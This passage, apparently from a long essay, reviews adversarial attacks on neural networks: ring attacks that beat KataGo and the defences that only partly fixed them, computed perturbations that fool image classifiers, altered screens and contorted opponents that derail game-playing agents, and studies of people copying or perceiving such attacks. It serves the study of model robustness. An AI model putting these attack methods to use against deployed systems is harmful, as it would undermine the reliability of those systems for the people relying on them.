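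Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary against the final program, starting from an early version of the original adversary that hadn't yet discovered rings. It found a ring attack and won 81% of its games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the program's computation. But at 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training didn't help. The original adversary had won 97% at that setting against the undefended network. Another adversary, which started from the finished original, won 91% at 512 visits and also failed at high visits.

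The 4% win rate is the best evidence that training on some rings protects against others, since the program had never played that adversary. But a low win rate can also mean the adversary got stuck on a poor method. Three of the intermediate programs had looked fairly safe because the adversaries trained against them won few games, yet the last adversary beat all three, even at high visits.

The defence also made the program worse at ordinary Go. With both sides at 4,096 visits, the final program lost 66% of its games to the undefended network it had started from. Training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, so running many more rounds would require a lot of computing power.

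### Variants that look alike to people

All nine adversaries attacked rings. They differed in where the ring was, how big it was and what the group inside it looked like. The last one, for example, tended to attack rings with a very small group inside. Tseng and colleagues write that people would find these differences subtle and would have about the same difficulty defending against each variant. Learning to beat one variant gave the program limited protection against the next.

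The researchers base this comparison on their own analysis of the games, not on a study of how people sort ring positions. But the correct defence, capturing the inside stones first, is nearly the same each time.

Wu thinks the variety is larger than it looks. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post announcing the results, Wu listed questions that change how a ring fight goes:

- Does the ring have no eye, a small one or a big one? If it has an eye, is it the two-headed-dragon kind?
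- Are the ring's stones connected solidly or loosely?
- Is the group inside dead, alive or unsettled?
- Is the ring racing to capture an outside group, making eyes of its own, or both?

Those answers alone allow 90 combinations: five possibilities for the eye, two for the connections, three for the inside group and three for the fight. Wu's list also includes the size of the ring, every group's liberties, repeated captures and rings within rings. An adversary that finds one weak spot gains little from finding others, so Wu expects each adversary to settle more or less arbitrarily on one or two weak spots, and fixing those would leave the rest open.

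This explains well why training on collected positions leaves gaps, but it doesn't fully account for the difference between KataGo and people. A person doesn't need to learn 90 cases, because someone who can count liberties in an ordinary capturing race can also count them in a ring. KataGo gets plenty of practice at ordinary races in self-play, and Wu's diagnosis is that too little of that practice carries over. Wu notes that some capturing races are hard even for professionals who have studied them all their lives, but the attacks that beat KataGo didn't depend on such races.

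### Changing the type of network

For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. In a transformer layer, each point can draw on information from any other point on the board, so a count doesn't have to travel along a chain stone by stone. If the double counting that Wu suspects came only from passing counts between neighbouring stones, the new network might have avoided it.

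Training on examples didn't remove the failure. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits without having trained against it. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

Weak play in general probably doesn't explain the transformer's vulnerability. The project's *Vision transformer* page describes the program as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, and with 65,536 it beat the 7-dan professional Yilun Yang. But the transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 21,000 for the undefended KataGo network, so the compute used for the attack looks large by comparison. The adversary's total training took 467% of the compute used to train the transformer, and the fine-tuning alone took about 73%.

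Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play a likely cause of the failure. Their transformer trained only on its own games, with no ring positions added, so their result doesn't show how quickly a transformer would learn about rings from examples. They also leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

A network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks has had more success. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), by Ju, Tai-Lin Wu and colleagues, introduced this design as ResTNet. The paper's 2025 version compares a ten-block ResTNet with a ten-block convolutional network, both trained on a million games between strong human players.

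The test used 24 games in which the original adversary had built a ring against KataGo. Each network took over each game at a position where the ring already existed and played 30 games from there, for a total of 720. The adversary's attack succeeded 70.44% of the time against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet.

Ju and colleagues also measured how well each network predicted who would own the ring's points. Predictions run from −1 to +1, so a completely wrong one has a squared error of 4. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. Predicting 0 for every point would have given an error of 1, slightly better than ResTNet's. ResTNet's average could also come from getting about 27% of the points completely wrong and the rest exactly right, which would match its results in play more closely.

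The improvement is large, but nobody trained a new adversary against ResTNet. The experiments on KataGo show that a program can beat the old adversary and still lose to a slightly different one. The test also began with the ring already on the board, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could steer ResTNet into a worse position.

The ordinary convolutional network in this experiment had learned from human games, not self-play, and it still misjudged rings badly. Self-play therefore can't be necessary for the failure, although it may make it worse. Large threatened rings are rare in both human games and self-play. But the network was small, and some of its errors may have come from having too few layers.

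### No concept, or an unfinished one

These results have two main readings. The first is that the programs have no general concept of a ring-shaped group. Training teaches them to handle certain kinds of ring, and the next adversary uses another kind. Thousands of ring games, or nine rounds in which almost a fifth of the games were against ring attackers, should have been enough to teach them something a novice can learn from an explanation.

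On the other reading, the retrained programs have a partial concept, which remains incomplete because the relevant positions are rare, search is limited and the programs learn from self-play. Wu's account supports this. So do the May 2023 network's wins without search and the fresh adversary's failure at 4,096 visits, since in both cases the program coped with many positions it had never seen. The gift attack suggests that rarity can cause a similar gap elsewhere. According to Wu, the choice of superko rule makes no difference in well over 99.9% of positions, and the network's predictions in gift positions don't change when Wu changes the rule.

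The partial reading fits the retrained networks better, because it accounts for their successes as well as their losses. But almost any mixed result can count as partial, which gives this reading an unfair advantage. It also has little bearing on the June 2022 network, which had not yet had the extra training. All these programs still lack the concept in the behavioural sense.

A better test would sort ring positions by kind, train networks on more and more of those kinds, and measure their mistakes on the kinds left out. The networks would be forming a general concept if those mistakes fell steadily, and learning separate cases if they hardly changed. The published experiments come close to this test when they set a retrained program against a new adversary, but the adversary chooses the positions, looking for those the program handles worst.

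Tseng and colleagues suggest other ways to remove the failure completely. A program could train against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself, or keep updating while someone is trying to exploit it. A poster in the *Ars Technica article about go* thread passed on the simpler idea of training KataGo on a board whose opposite edges join, where rings come up more often. None of these ideas has a published result on rings.

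### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

There is little evidence about how current versions of KataGo handle rings. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page indicates that work on blind spots continued through 2025. It warns that a network posted that April, which competitive users had tuned privately, might lack some of the latest fixes, but doesn't say whether those fixes involved rings. The page also says that one very small network would be even weaker than other Go networks in capturing races and with very large groups. So in 2025 the project still treated large groups as a general weakness of such programs.

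On July 29, 2026, the KataGo project made its first official release with support for transformers, which it described as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. The main training run began switching to them on August 25, and by mid-November a transformer was its highest-rated network. If the run still starts some games from ring positions, these networks combine two remedies that Tseng and colleagues tested only separately, with far more computation than their transformer had.

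As of mid-November 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks on rings or trained an adversary against them. The most recent KataGo network with published attack results dates from May 2024. The new networks' higher ratings don't show whether they still fail on rings, because the ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, which seldom build large rings that are in danger.

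## Attacks that need machine precision

Some of the first researchers to study attacks that only a computer can carry out thought the attacks did bear on a model's concepts. This contradicts the other half of the disputed inference, which is that such failures are noise and have no bearing on concepts. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took the attacks as a sign that image classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels, and compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, which looks convincing until a visitor leaves the usual route.

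"Noise" is also a poor name for a computed perturbation, because networks handle random noise fairly well. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise added, and it misclassified 86% to 90% of the attacked digits, about as many as a network trained without noise. Training on computed perturbations cut the error rate to 17.9%. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) found that computed perturbations were orders of magnitude more effective than random ones on the Atari game Pong.

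### Adding up small changes

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label based on the sign of the total. A 224-by-224-pixel colour picture contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose every weight is either 1 or -1, and an attacker may raise or lower each number by one small unit.

To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker increases every number with a positive weight and decreases every number with a negative one. Each change adds 1, so the score rises by 150,528. If the attacker picks the directions at random, about half the changes lower the score and nearly cancel the rest. The score then typically moves by about 388, the square root of 150,528, so the calculated perturbation moves it about 388 times as far as a random one of the same size.

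The attacker can also get many of the directions wrong.

| Share of directions wrong | Change in the score | Compared with a typical random perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150,528 | 388 times |
| 10% | 120,422 | 310 times |
| 25% | 75,264 | 194 times |
| 40% | 30,106 | 78 times |

This attack keeps 80% of its effect when 10% of the directions are wrong, so it tolerates errors well, as the ring attack does. A person can't carry it out because there are so many directions to specify. A linear classifier has the same weak directions for every picture, so someone who memorised all 150,528 could reuse them, but they follow no pattern that would make them easier to remember. Goodfellow and colleagues show the directions for a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Using them raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, but a person wouldn't recognise them as related to either digit.

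*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives a formula for a change that exactly reverses a linear classifier's score:

change to each input = 2 × (size of the score) ÷ (sum of the sizes of all the weights)

Suppose the inputs also have size 1 and the picture's score is 388, about what an unrelated pattern would get. To turn that score into −388, each input needs to change by 2 × 388 ÷ 150,528, or about half a percent. This counts as a mistake only if the correct label stays the same, so the picture has to be further from the true boundary between the classes than from the classifier's boundary.

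Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, made agents play the Atari game Breakout much worse by changing only 0.01% of the input. The hard part for a person is knowing which pixels to alter in each new frame, just as it is hard to know where to put the two stones that Lan and colleagues add to a Go board.

The linear calculation only partly explains attacks on deep networks, because it assumes that a network behaves almost linearly near any given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are considerably less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The number of inputs still seems to matter. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares the same kinds of pictures at different resolutions. On one dataset, the average squared change needed to fool a classifier fell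 to about a fifteenth as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. The study does not establish whether the cause is the geometry of large inputs, the structure of real pictures or the networks themselves.

We also can't learn much about a network's concepts from the calculation, because it works whatever the weights respond to. To learn about the concepts, we have to ask why a network gives weight to patterns that people can't see.

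### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these patterns are often good evidence about the right label. They define a feature as any quantity computed from a picture. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and fragile (their term is "non-robust") if a small perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use a faint texture as readily as a tail or ears.

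Their main experiment tested whether perturbations contain such features:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog.
2. Choose a new label for it, such as "cat".
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network label the picture "cat".
4. Store the altered picture with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
5. Do this for the whole training set, then train a new network on nothing else.
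6. Test the new network on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled throughout to a person. If the perturbations were meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real cats. The table gives the network's accuracy on two sets of pictures. The first set has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
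|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row, which uses a fixed rule, is the stricter test. *Robust Feature Leakage*, Gabriel Goh's comment on the experiment, showed that with random labels, a little information about ordinary visible features can leak into the new training set. With a fixed rule, every dog might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned from visible shapes would label real dogs as cats and do worse than guessing. The new network still scored 43.7%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with a fixed rule.

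On this account, a perturbation towards "cat" adds a feature that correlates with cats in photographs. The classifier lacks the human concept but has another that fits the data very well. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, because it is people who decide that the two pictures are alike. KataGo's error about rings is harder to excuse this way, because the rules of Go set a standard that doesn't depend on human perception.

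The two concepts may also overlap. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), by Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, describes fragile features that respond to small patterns which look meaningless alone but are entangled with patterns people would recognise. A perturbation could then look like static but still act on part of a familiar concept.

### Flaws of a single network

Ilyas and colleagues accepted that fragile features might not be the only cause of adversarial examples. Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fooled one network but didn't transfer to others. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations, the new network failed to learn, so the perturbations were just bugs in the network under attack.

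Crawford and colleagues worked out how common such bugs are. For each network they attacked, they trained four more in the same way from different random starting points. If a perturbation changes the average answer of these four about as much as swapping in a real picture of the other class would, it probably uses features of the data. If it hardly changes their average answer, it exploits a quirk of the attacked network. In the next table, a successful attack is a bug if it changed the other networks' average answer less than a tenth as much as a real swap would. Perturbation sizes are in steps on the usual 0-to-255 pixel scale.

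| Largest change to each value | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks that were bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The assumption that machine-precision attacks find wrong outputs at scattered points fits these bugs quite well. In a separate test, the researchers made perturbations designed not to transfer. Small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes restored the correct label about 86% of the time, while ordinary attacks still worked after the same changes about 95% of the time. But at 8 steps, a standard size for testing defences, almost none of the successful attacks were bugs.

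The tenth is an arbitrary cutoff, and Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds of attack lie on a continuous spectrum. But they seem to have partly separate remedies. One training method favours networks whose output changes little when their weights shift slightly. It cut the share of bugs at the smallest size to 27.8% but didn't make the fragile features any harder to manipulate.

An attack can exploit a quirk of one network or something that many networks learn from the same data. Both kinds require a computer and leave the picture looking unchanged, so we can't tell which kind an attack is from the fact that it needs a computer.

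### Features that share space

A third explanation starts from how networks store information. A layer can represent more features than it has values if each feature is a pattern across many values and the patterns overlap. This is called superposition. It works because any one picture contains only a few of the features, so the overlapping patterns rarely interfere with each other.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that attacks exploit the overlaps between features. As an invented example, suppose the pattern for "cat" overlaps by 5% with each of 100 unrelated features. Raising one of those features by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the signal for "cat", which has little effect. Raising all 100 by the same amount adds 0.5. The perturbation looks like static because the features it raises have nothing in common except their overlap with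 "cat".

The researchers trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 values and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, superposition increased, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Training the networks on attacks reduced superposition. The researchers couldn't control superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they estimated it by how well a second network could separate the classifier's activations into features. The separation worked better for versions of ResNet18 that resist attacks, as expected if those versions have less superposition. Pictures altered by a strong attack also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as unaltered pictures did.

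Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further in predicting particular attacks. Their small networks had to pick the class with the most evidence. When a network had as many internal values as classes, its features didn't have to overlap, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer values, attacks succeeded, in directions close to those the researchers had calculated from the overlaps. Attacks transferred to another network 5% of the time when the training data let each network arrange its features freely, and 98% when the data forced nearly identical arrangements.

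The results for image classifiers are less clear. Stevinson and colleagues forced a ten-class classifier to pass everything through two values before answering. One attack that made it mistake a truck for a car also weakened "horse" and strengthened "ship", as the overlaps predicted. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two values, but only 0.16 with ten. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary.

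If superposition is the cause, a network could represent both cats and dogs properly and still fail, because the attack activates "cat" through unrelated features. The network would then have the concept of a cat in the representational sense, and probably in the causal sense too, since the attack changes the output by activating that concept. Millière and Rathkopf warn against mistaking this kind of interference for missing competence, and it is the strongest reason to think that a machine-precision exploit doesn't reveal a missing concept.

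But interference may also cause errors that people can describe and trigger by hand. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how close together language models represent pairs of concepts, such as a fact and the language of the question. The closer the two were, the more often the model failed when it had to combine them. Anyone can write a question that combines two concepts. This is a correlation, so something else could explain both the closeness and the errors. If Lu and colleagues are right, a single weakness in how networks store concepts can lead to both kinds of exploit.

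The relabelling experiment doesn't settle whether fragile features or superposition is the better explanation. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the new network could learn about cats because the perturbations contained overlapping pieces of features useful for recognising cats.

### How much static counts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, asked how large a range of pictures a network confidently puts in one class. They started from random static and had a computer adjust it until the network was more than 90% sure of its answer. After doing this many times, they measured how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied in, using the formula

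d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If the variation is equal in all n directions, d equals n. If it all lies along one direction, d equals 1.

Among pictures made of 3,072 numbers, those that an ordinary network confidently labelled as one class varied in about 3,060 directions, while photographs of a single class varied in about 10. For pictures made of 150,528 numbers, the figures were more than 130,000 and about 20. Nearly all the computed pictures still looked like static. So the region that such a network labels "cat" passes close to practically any picture, and the wrong answers aren't just a few isolated points.

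In the behavioural sense of "concept", this is a much larger failure than KataGo's. The researchers compared 18 networks and found that those that resisted attacks better had narrower classes. Even the most robust networks had about 250 directions, and the computed pictures were recognisable as a horse, dog or deer in only a few of their narrowest classes.

A network that needs only a slight adjustment to static will get a high figure almost automatically, because every computed picture starts as static, which already varies in almost every direction. CLIP, a network that pairs pictures with text, matched "A photo of a bedroom" and a string of random letters to similarly wide ranges of pictures. The width therefore shows that a network accepts far too many pictures, but not whether it has learned anything about bedrooms.

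### Agents that see altered screens

The first attacks on programs that act, rather than just label pictures, were on agents playing Atari games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang and colleagues altered the images that agents received in four games. Changing each pixel value by 0.001 often cut an agent's score by half or more. The altered images were indistinguishable from the originals when converted to the ordinary 8-bit format.

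A person at the controls couldn't carry out this attack even with every number written down, because it has to alter the image between the game and the agent. This is a problem of access, separate from the problem of precision. The attack doesn't have to alter every frame. Kos and Song used the agent's estimate of its prospects to attack only the frames where an attack was likely to do the most harm, and Qu and colleagues completely misled one Breakout agent by altering 1% of frames.

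As with KataGo's rings, defences changed the form of the weakness. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) reports that after agents were trained on attacks, the smallest perturbations that still worked were made up more of broad, smooth patterns than of fine static.

### Two stones that shouldn't matter

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, had to define a small perturbation for Go, where people can see every change to the board. They added one or two stones under three conditions:

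- Each added stone is "meaningless", meaning that playing it has about the same effect on the chance of winning as passing.
- A strong program running 800 simulations per move gives nearly the same estimate before and after.
- The program under attack plays well in the original position and badly in the altered one, and a much weaker player can see the mistake.

The extra stones can mislead the strong program too, so the researchers made it evaluate the move that was best on the original board. They also placed the stones only inside territory one player already held, where people can easily tell that a move is pointless.

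Adding two stones was enough to make KataGo play a losing move in 58% of a set of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games when KataGo used 50 simulations per move. Against networks playing without search, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Amateurs who checked the examples agreed that the move was obviously inferior in 90% of them. In one example, KataGo correctly chose to capture a large white group on the original board, but with two irrelevant stones added, it saved four of its own stones instead.

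KataGo can still find the capture when there is a stone in a distant corner. Lan and colleagues explain that the altered position makes the policy give the right move a very low probability, so a short search barely explores it. More search generally makes the attack harder. The error looks more like a failure of performance than of competence, although a player who understood that the stone was irrelevant wouldn't be distracted by it. The gift attack is an intermediate case and also gets harder with more search.

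Wang and colleagues call the altered positions unrealistic for two reasons. First, KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, and in these positions the history implies that KataGo has just played a seemingly poor move. Second, an attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

The second objection matters for security but not much for concepts, since an artificial position can still be informative, as Wu's edited rings are. The first objection is more serious, because the strange move history, rather than the stones, could be misleading the network. Testing the network on the same boards without any move history would help to separate these two possible causes.

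### An opponent that falls over

An attacker usually can't edit what another agent sees, but can choose how to behave in front of it. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), which led to the attacks on KataGo, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested this with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Each robot receives both robots' joint positions. The researchers froze a trained runner and trained a new blocker against it for less than 3% as many steps as the runner had trained for.

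The new blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up. The runner should have run past it, but usually failed to finish. The new blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the blocker's reported position at a typical starting point. The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker, losing 78% of the time, but it beat the fallen one 99% of the time. So the runner could still run well, and the fallen blocker had been winning because of what the runner saw, not by getting in its way.

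Strangeness alone didn't explain the result either. A blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move its joints at all each won less than 1% of the time. This makes the attack hard to classify. It depends on an exact posture that came from training, so telling someone to fall over in front of the runner isn't enough for them to carry it out. A limp robot also falls over, and it loses. A person might still be able to learn the posture by practising with the robot's controls.

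The test with the hidden blocker weakens the case that the runner lacks a concept of running, but it supports the view that the runner makes a narrower systematic error, mishandling information about its opponent's body when that body is in certain positions. Further training protected the runner against this blocker, but the researchers then trained another that beat it. The new blocker won by physically getting in the way, unlike the first. The researchers took this difference as a hopeful sign that repeated retraining might protect against a range of opponents.

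They also found that humanoid robots were much more vulnerable than simpler four-legged ones, whose opponents have fewer joints to observe. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) followed this up with robots that observed only a few numbers. The adversary, a simulated human, learned to loiter near a corner, which made the robot freeze. A real person could seemingly copy this easily. The robots had trained only with a simulated human who moved at random, so they had probably rarely seen someone stay in one place.

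## Studies with human participants

People can carry out some attacks on image classifiers by hand if a computer prepares the attack first. In *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a program worked out where to draw a few straight black lines on a picture so that a classifier would mislabel it. Four volunteers then copied the lines with a marker pen.

### Copying lines from a template

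Every 100 steps, the program adds ten random lines, then keeps those whose positions most influence the classifier's answer. Between additions, it shifts the ends of the lines in whatever direction makes the classifier do worse. One version also allows for unsteady hands by testing each set of lines in four slightly different copies, with the ends moved by up to 2.5% of the picture's width or height and a quarter of the ink missing.

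Khachaturov and colleagues tested the lines, all drawn by computer, on 500 photographs and a classifier from the widely used YOLOv8 family. One line changed the label of 15.2% of the photographs, four changed 54.8%, nine changed 81.8% and twelve changed 87.8%.

Each volunteer received 80 sheets. Each sheet showed the original picture, the lines alone, the picture with the lines added, and a clean copy to draw on. The researchers scanned the sheets and ran the scans through the classifier. Scanning alone changed the labels of about a third of the unmarked pictures, so the researchers excluded those. They also counted only pictures that had fooled the classifier when the computer drew the lines. The table shows how often the hand-drawn copies changed the label, counting any wrong label as a success.

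| How the program placed the lines | 3 to 7 lines | 8 to 12 lines | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without allowing for drawing errors | 62.5% | 34.8% | 46.2% |
| Allowing for drawing errors | 100% | 68.4% | 77.8% |

Extra lines improved the computer's results but worsened the volunteers', probably because people find it hard to copy many lines accurately. The samples were small, and the overall percentages match 18 successes out of 39 and 21 out of 27. The researchers also didn't test lines that people drew wherever they liked, so some of the labels might have changed anyway.

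In a second test, four students used black tape to copy a pattern around a paper cup, without covering the cup. The classifier had labeled the cup a beer glass with 87% confidence. With the tape in place, it gave other labels, such as "bucket" and "paintbrush", even when the students had visibly misplaced the tape.

The volunteers carried out an exploit by hand without understanding it, much as a Go player could place every stone by hand while hearing a computer's moves through an earpiece. They wouldn't have known where to draw on the next picture until the researchers ran the program again. The argument that an exploit shows an AI lacks a concept assumes that the person carrying it out has a compressed strategy in mind. The volunteers didn't need one, because the template was on the page in front of them.

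We learn little from the fact that a person can execute an exploit. It matters more whether they can make it work in a new case without another template. Pelrine did this with the ring attack, against programs that the trained adversary rarely beat. The lines are closer to a machine-precision exploit because each new picture needs its own calculation, although a person can draw them without a computer.

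### Guessing the machine's answer

People might still understand an attack they couldn't have computed. If they can tell from an altered picture what a classifier will mistake it for, the classifier's errors must follow patterns that people can recognise.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments with 1,800 online participants to test whether people can predict how a machine labels such images. They told most participants that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its labels. Many of the pictures were fooling images, which are patterns that a computer adjusts until a classifier confidently labels them as an object. One was a round golden blob that the classifier labelled "bagel". Other experiments used altered digits, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and 3D objects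 with altered surfaces.

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed with the machine.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
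| Fooling images: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Pick which of eight static-like images fits a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine choices | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
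| Photographs with an altered corner, two choices | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects, two choices | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most in the two experiments where participants chose from 48 labels. Someone guessing at random would match the machine on one of the 48 images on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with it. They also counted half of those with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues point out that about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the machine on this measure. None of the 335 people in these experiments agreed with the machine on even half of the images.

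Both papers are partly right. The 88% in the table is far above the 45% that blind guessing would produce, so people picked up on something in the images. But they matched the machine on only about five of the 48 images, so they were far from being able to predict what it would do.

Dujmović and colleagues then showed how much the result depends on which wrong labels people are offered. They gave 200 people ten of the fooling images with four labels each. For half the participants, the three wrong labels were random, and average agreement with the classifier was 49.8%, against 25% by chance. For the other half, the researchers picked wrong labels that shared visible features with the image, and agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, one image that the classifier called a volcano contained a bright orange curve, so the other choices were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

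Cohen's *d*, a common measure of the size of such effects, divides a difference by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The advantage over chance had a *d* of 1.54 with random labels and 0.30 with the similar ones. The classifier had given its answer more than 99% confidence when choosing among all 1,000 of its labels, including the lighter and the lamp.

The researchers chose the similar labels by eye to make the task hard, so 28.5% isn't a fair estimate of how well people read such images in general. It does suggest that participants mostly used broad cues such as colour and curvature, which narrow down the options without settling on one. In another experiment, replacing an image with a different one that the classifier gave the same label could move agreement from well above chance to well below it. When the researchers made their own static-like images,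 participants didn't do better than chance on any of them.

Zhou and Firestone suggested that people tend to see the resemblance when the altered pattern is visible, fools many systems and is aimed at a classifier with human-level accuracy. Dujmović and colleagues ran something close to a test of this, using 20 images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks. People again did well when the wrong labels were random (*d* = 1.87), but scored slightly below chance when they were similar (*d* = 0.31). With the similar labels, two networks picked at random agreed more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time. Whether this refutes the suggestion depends on what "resemblance" means, because an image can look more like a volcano than a penguin and still look more like a lamp than either.

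Zhou and Firestone also question whether the classifier is making the mistake it seems to make. A cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. Most classifiers can't make that distinction, because they have to choose a label from their list even when the picture shows nothing. "Bagel" may mean only that the blob looks more like a bagel than like anything else on the list. This is a good reason not to infer much from fooling images about whether a classifier has the concept of a bagel. It applies less to an altered photograph of a cat, where the correct label is on the list and the classifier chooses a different one.

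### Perturbations that sway people

Computed perturbations can also push people towards a wrong answer, at least a little. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) calculated changes to pictures that fooled ten networks at once. The networks had an added layer that blurs each picture roughly as the eye does. The researchers showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns to cut short further processing. Participants chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

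The perturbations were visible, at 32 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, so they might have caused errors just by making the pictures messier. To check, the researchers also added each perturbation upside down, which makes the pictures just as messy but has almost no effect on networks. The table counts the participants who did worse with the attack.

| Pictures | Participants | Worse than on unaltered pictures | Worse than with the perturbation upside down |
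|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to call it a cat or a dog. In all three groups, they chose the label the perturbation favoured more than half the time, which visual noise alone wouldn't explain.

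*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and apparently the same data. It reports an increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down version (*d* = 0.66). The same attack succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two networks that Elsayed and colleagues had not used to compute it.

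People who can look for as long as they like generally still label attacked pictures correctly, but the attack may cause some errors. In a version of the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, Veerabadran and colleagues found errors on 13.5% of attacked pictures and 8.9% of comparison pictures (*d* = 0.45). They think the difference could be partly because such large changes covered up useful parts of the animals.

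Their main experiments avoided that problem by using much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 steps, and asking a different question. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture side by side, with no time limit. In one experiment, a computer had altered the versions so that networks would misclassify them as two different objects. Google DeepMind (2024) gives the example of a vase, altered towards "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other. Participants had to say which version looked more like a cat. They typically felt that their choice was arbitrary, since neither looked anything like a cat.

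Yet their choices leaned the same way as the networks'. Across three experiments with about 390 people each, participants picked the predicted picture roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In the experiment with two wrong objects, people answered differently about the same pair of pictures depending on which object the researchers asked about, so they weren't just choosing the sharper or more distorted picture. The effect was small but still present at 2 steps (*d* of about 0.2). In that experiment, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time at 2 steps, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers hadn't used to make the pictures.

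A 2-point lean is too small to be useful as an exploit, and the participants made few errors when naming what was in a single picture. But the lean counts against calling the perturbations noise, because there is no reason to expect random static to make a vase look slightly more cat-like to people. The result fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations often contain patterns that really are associated with the label, and it suggests that human vision responds weakly to some of them.

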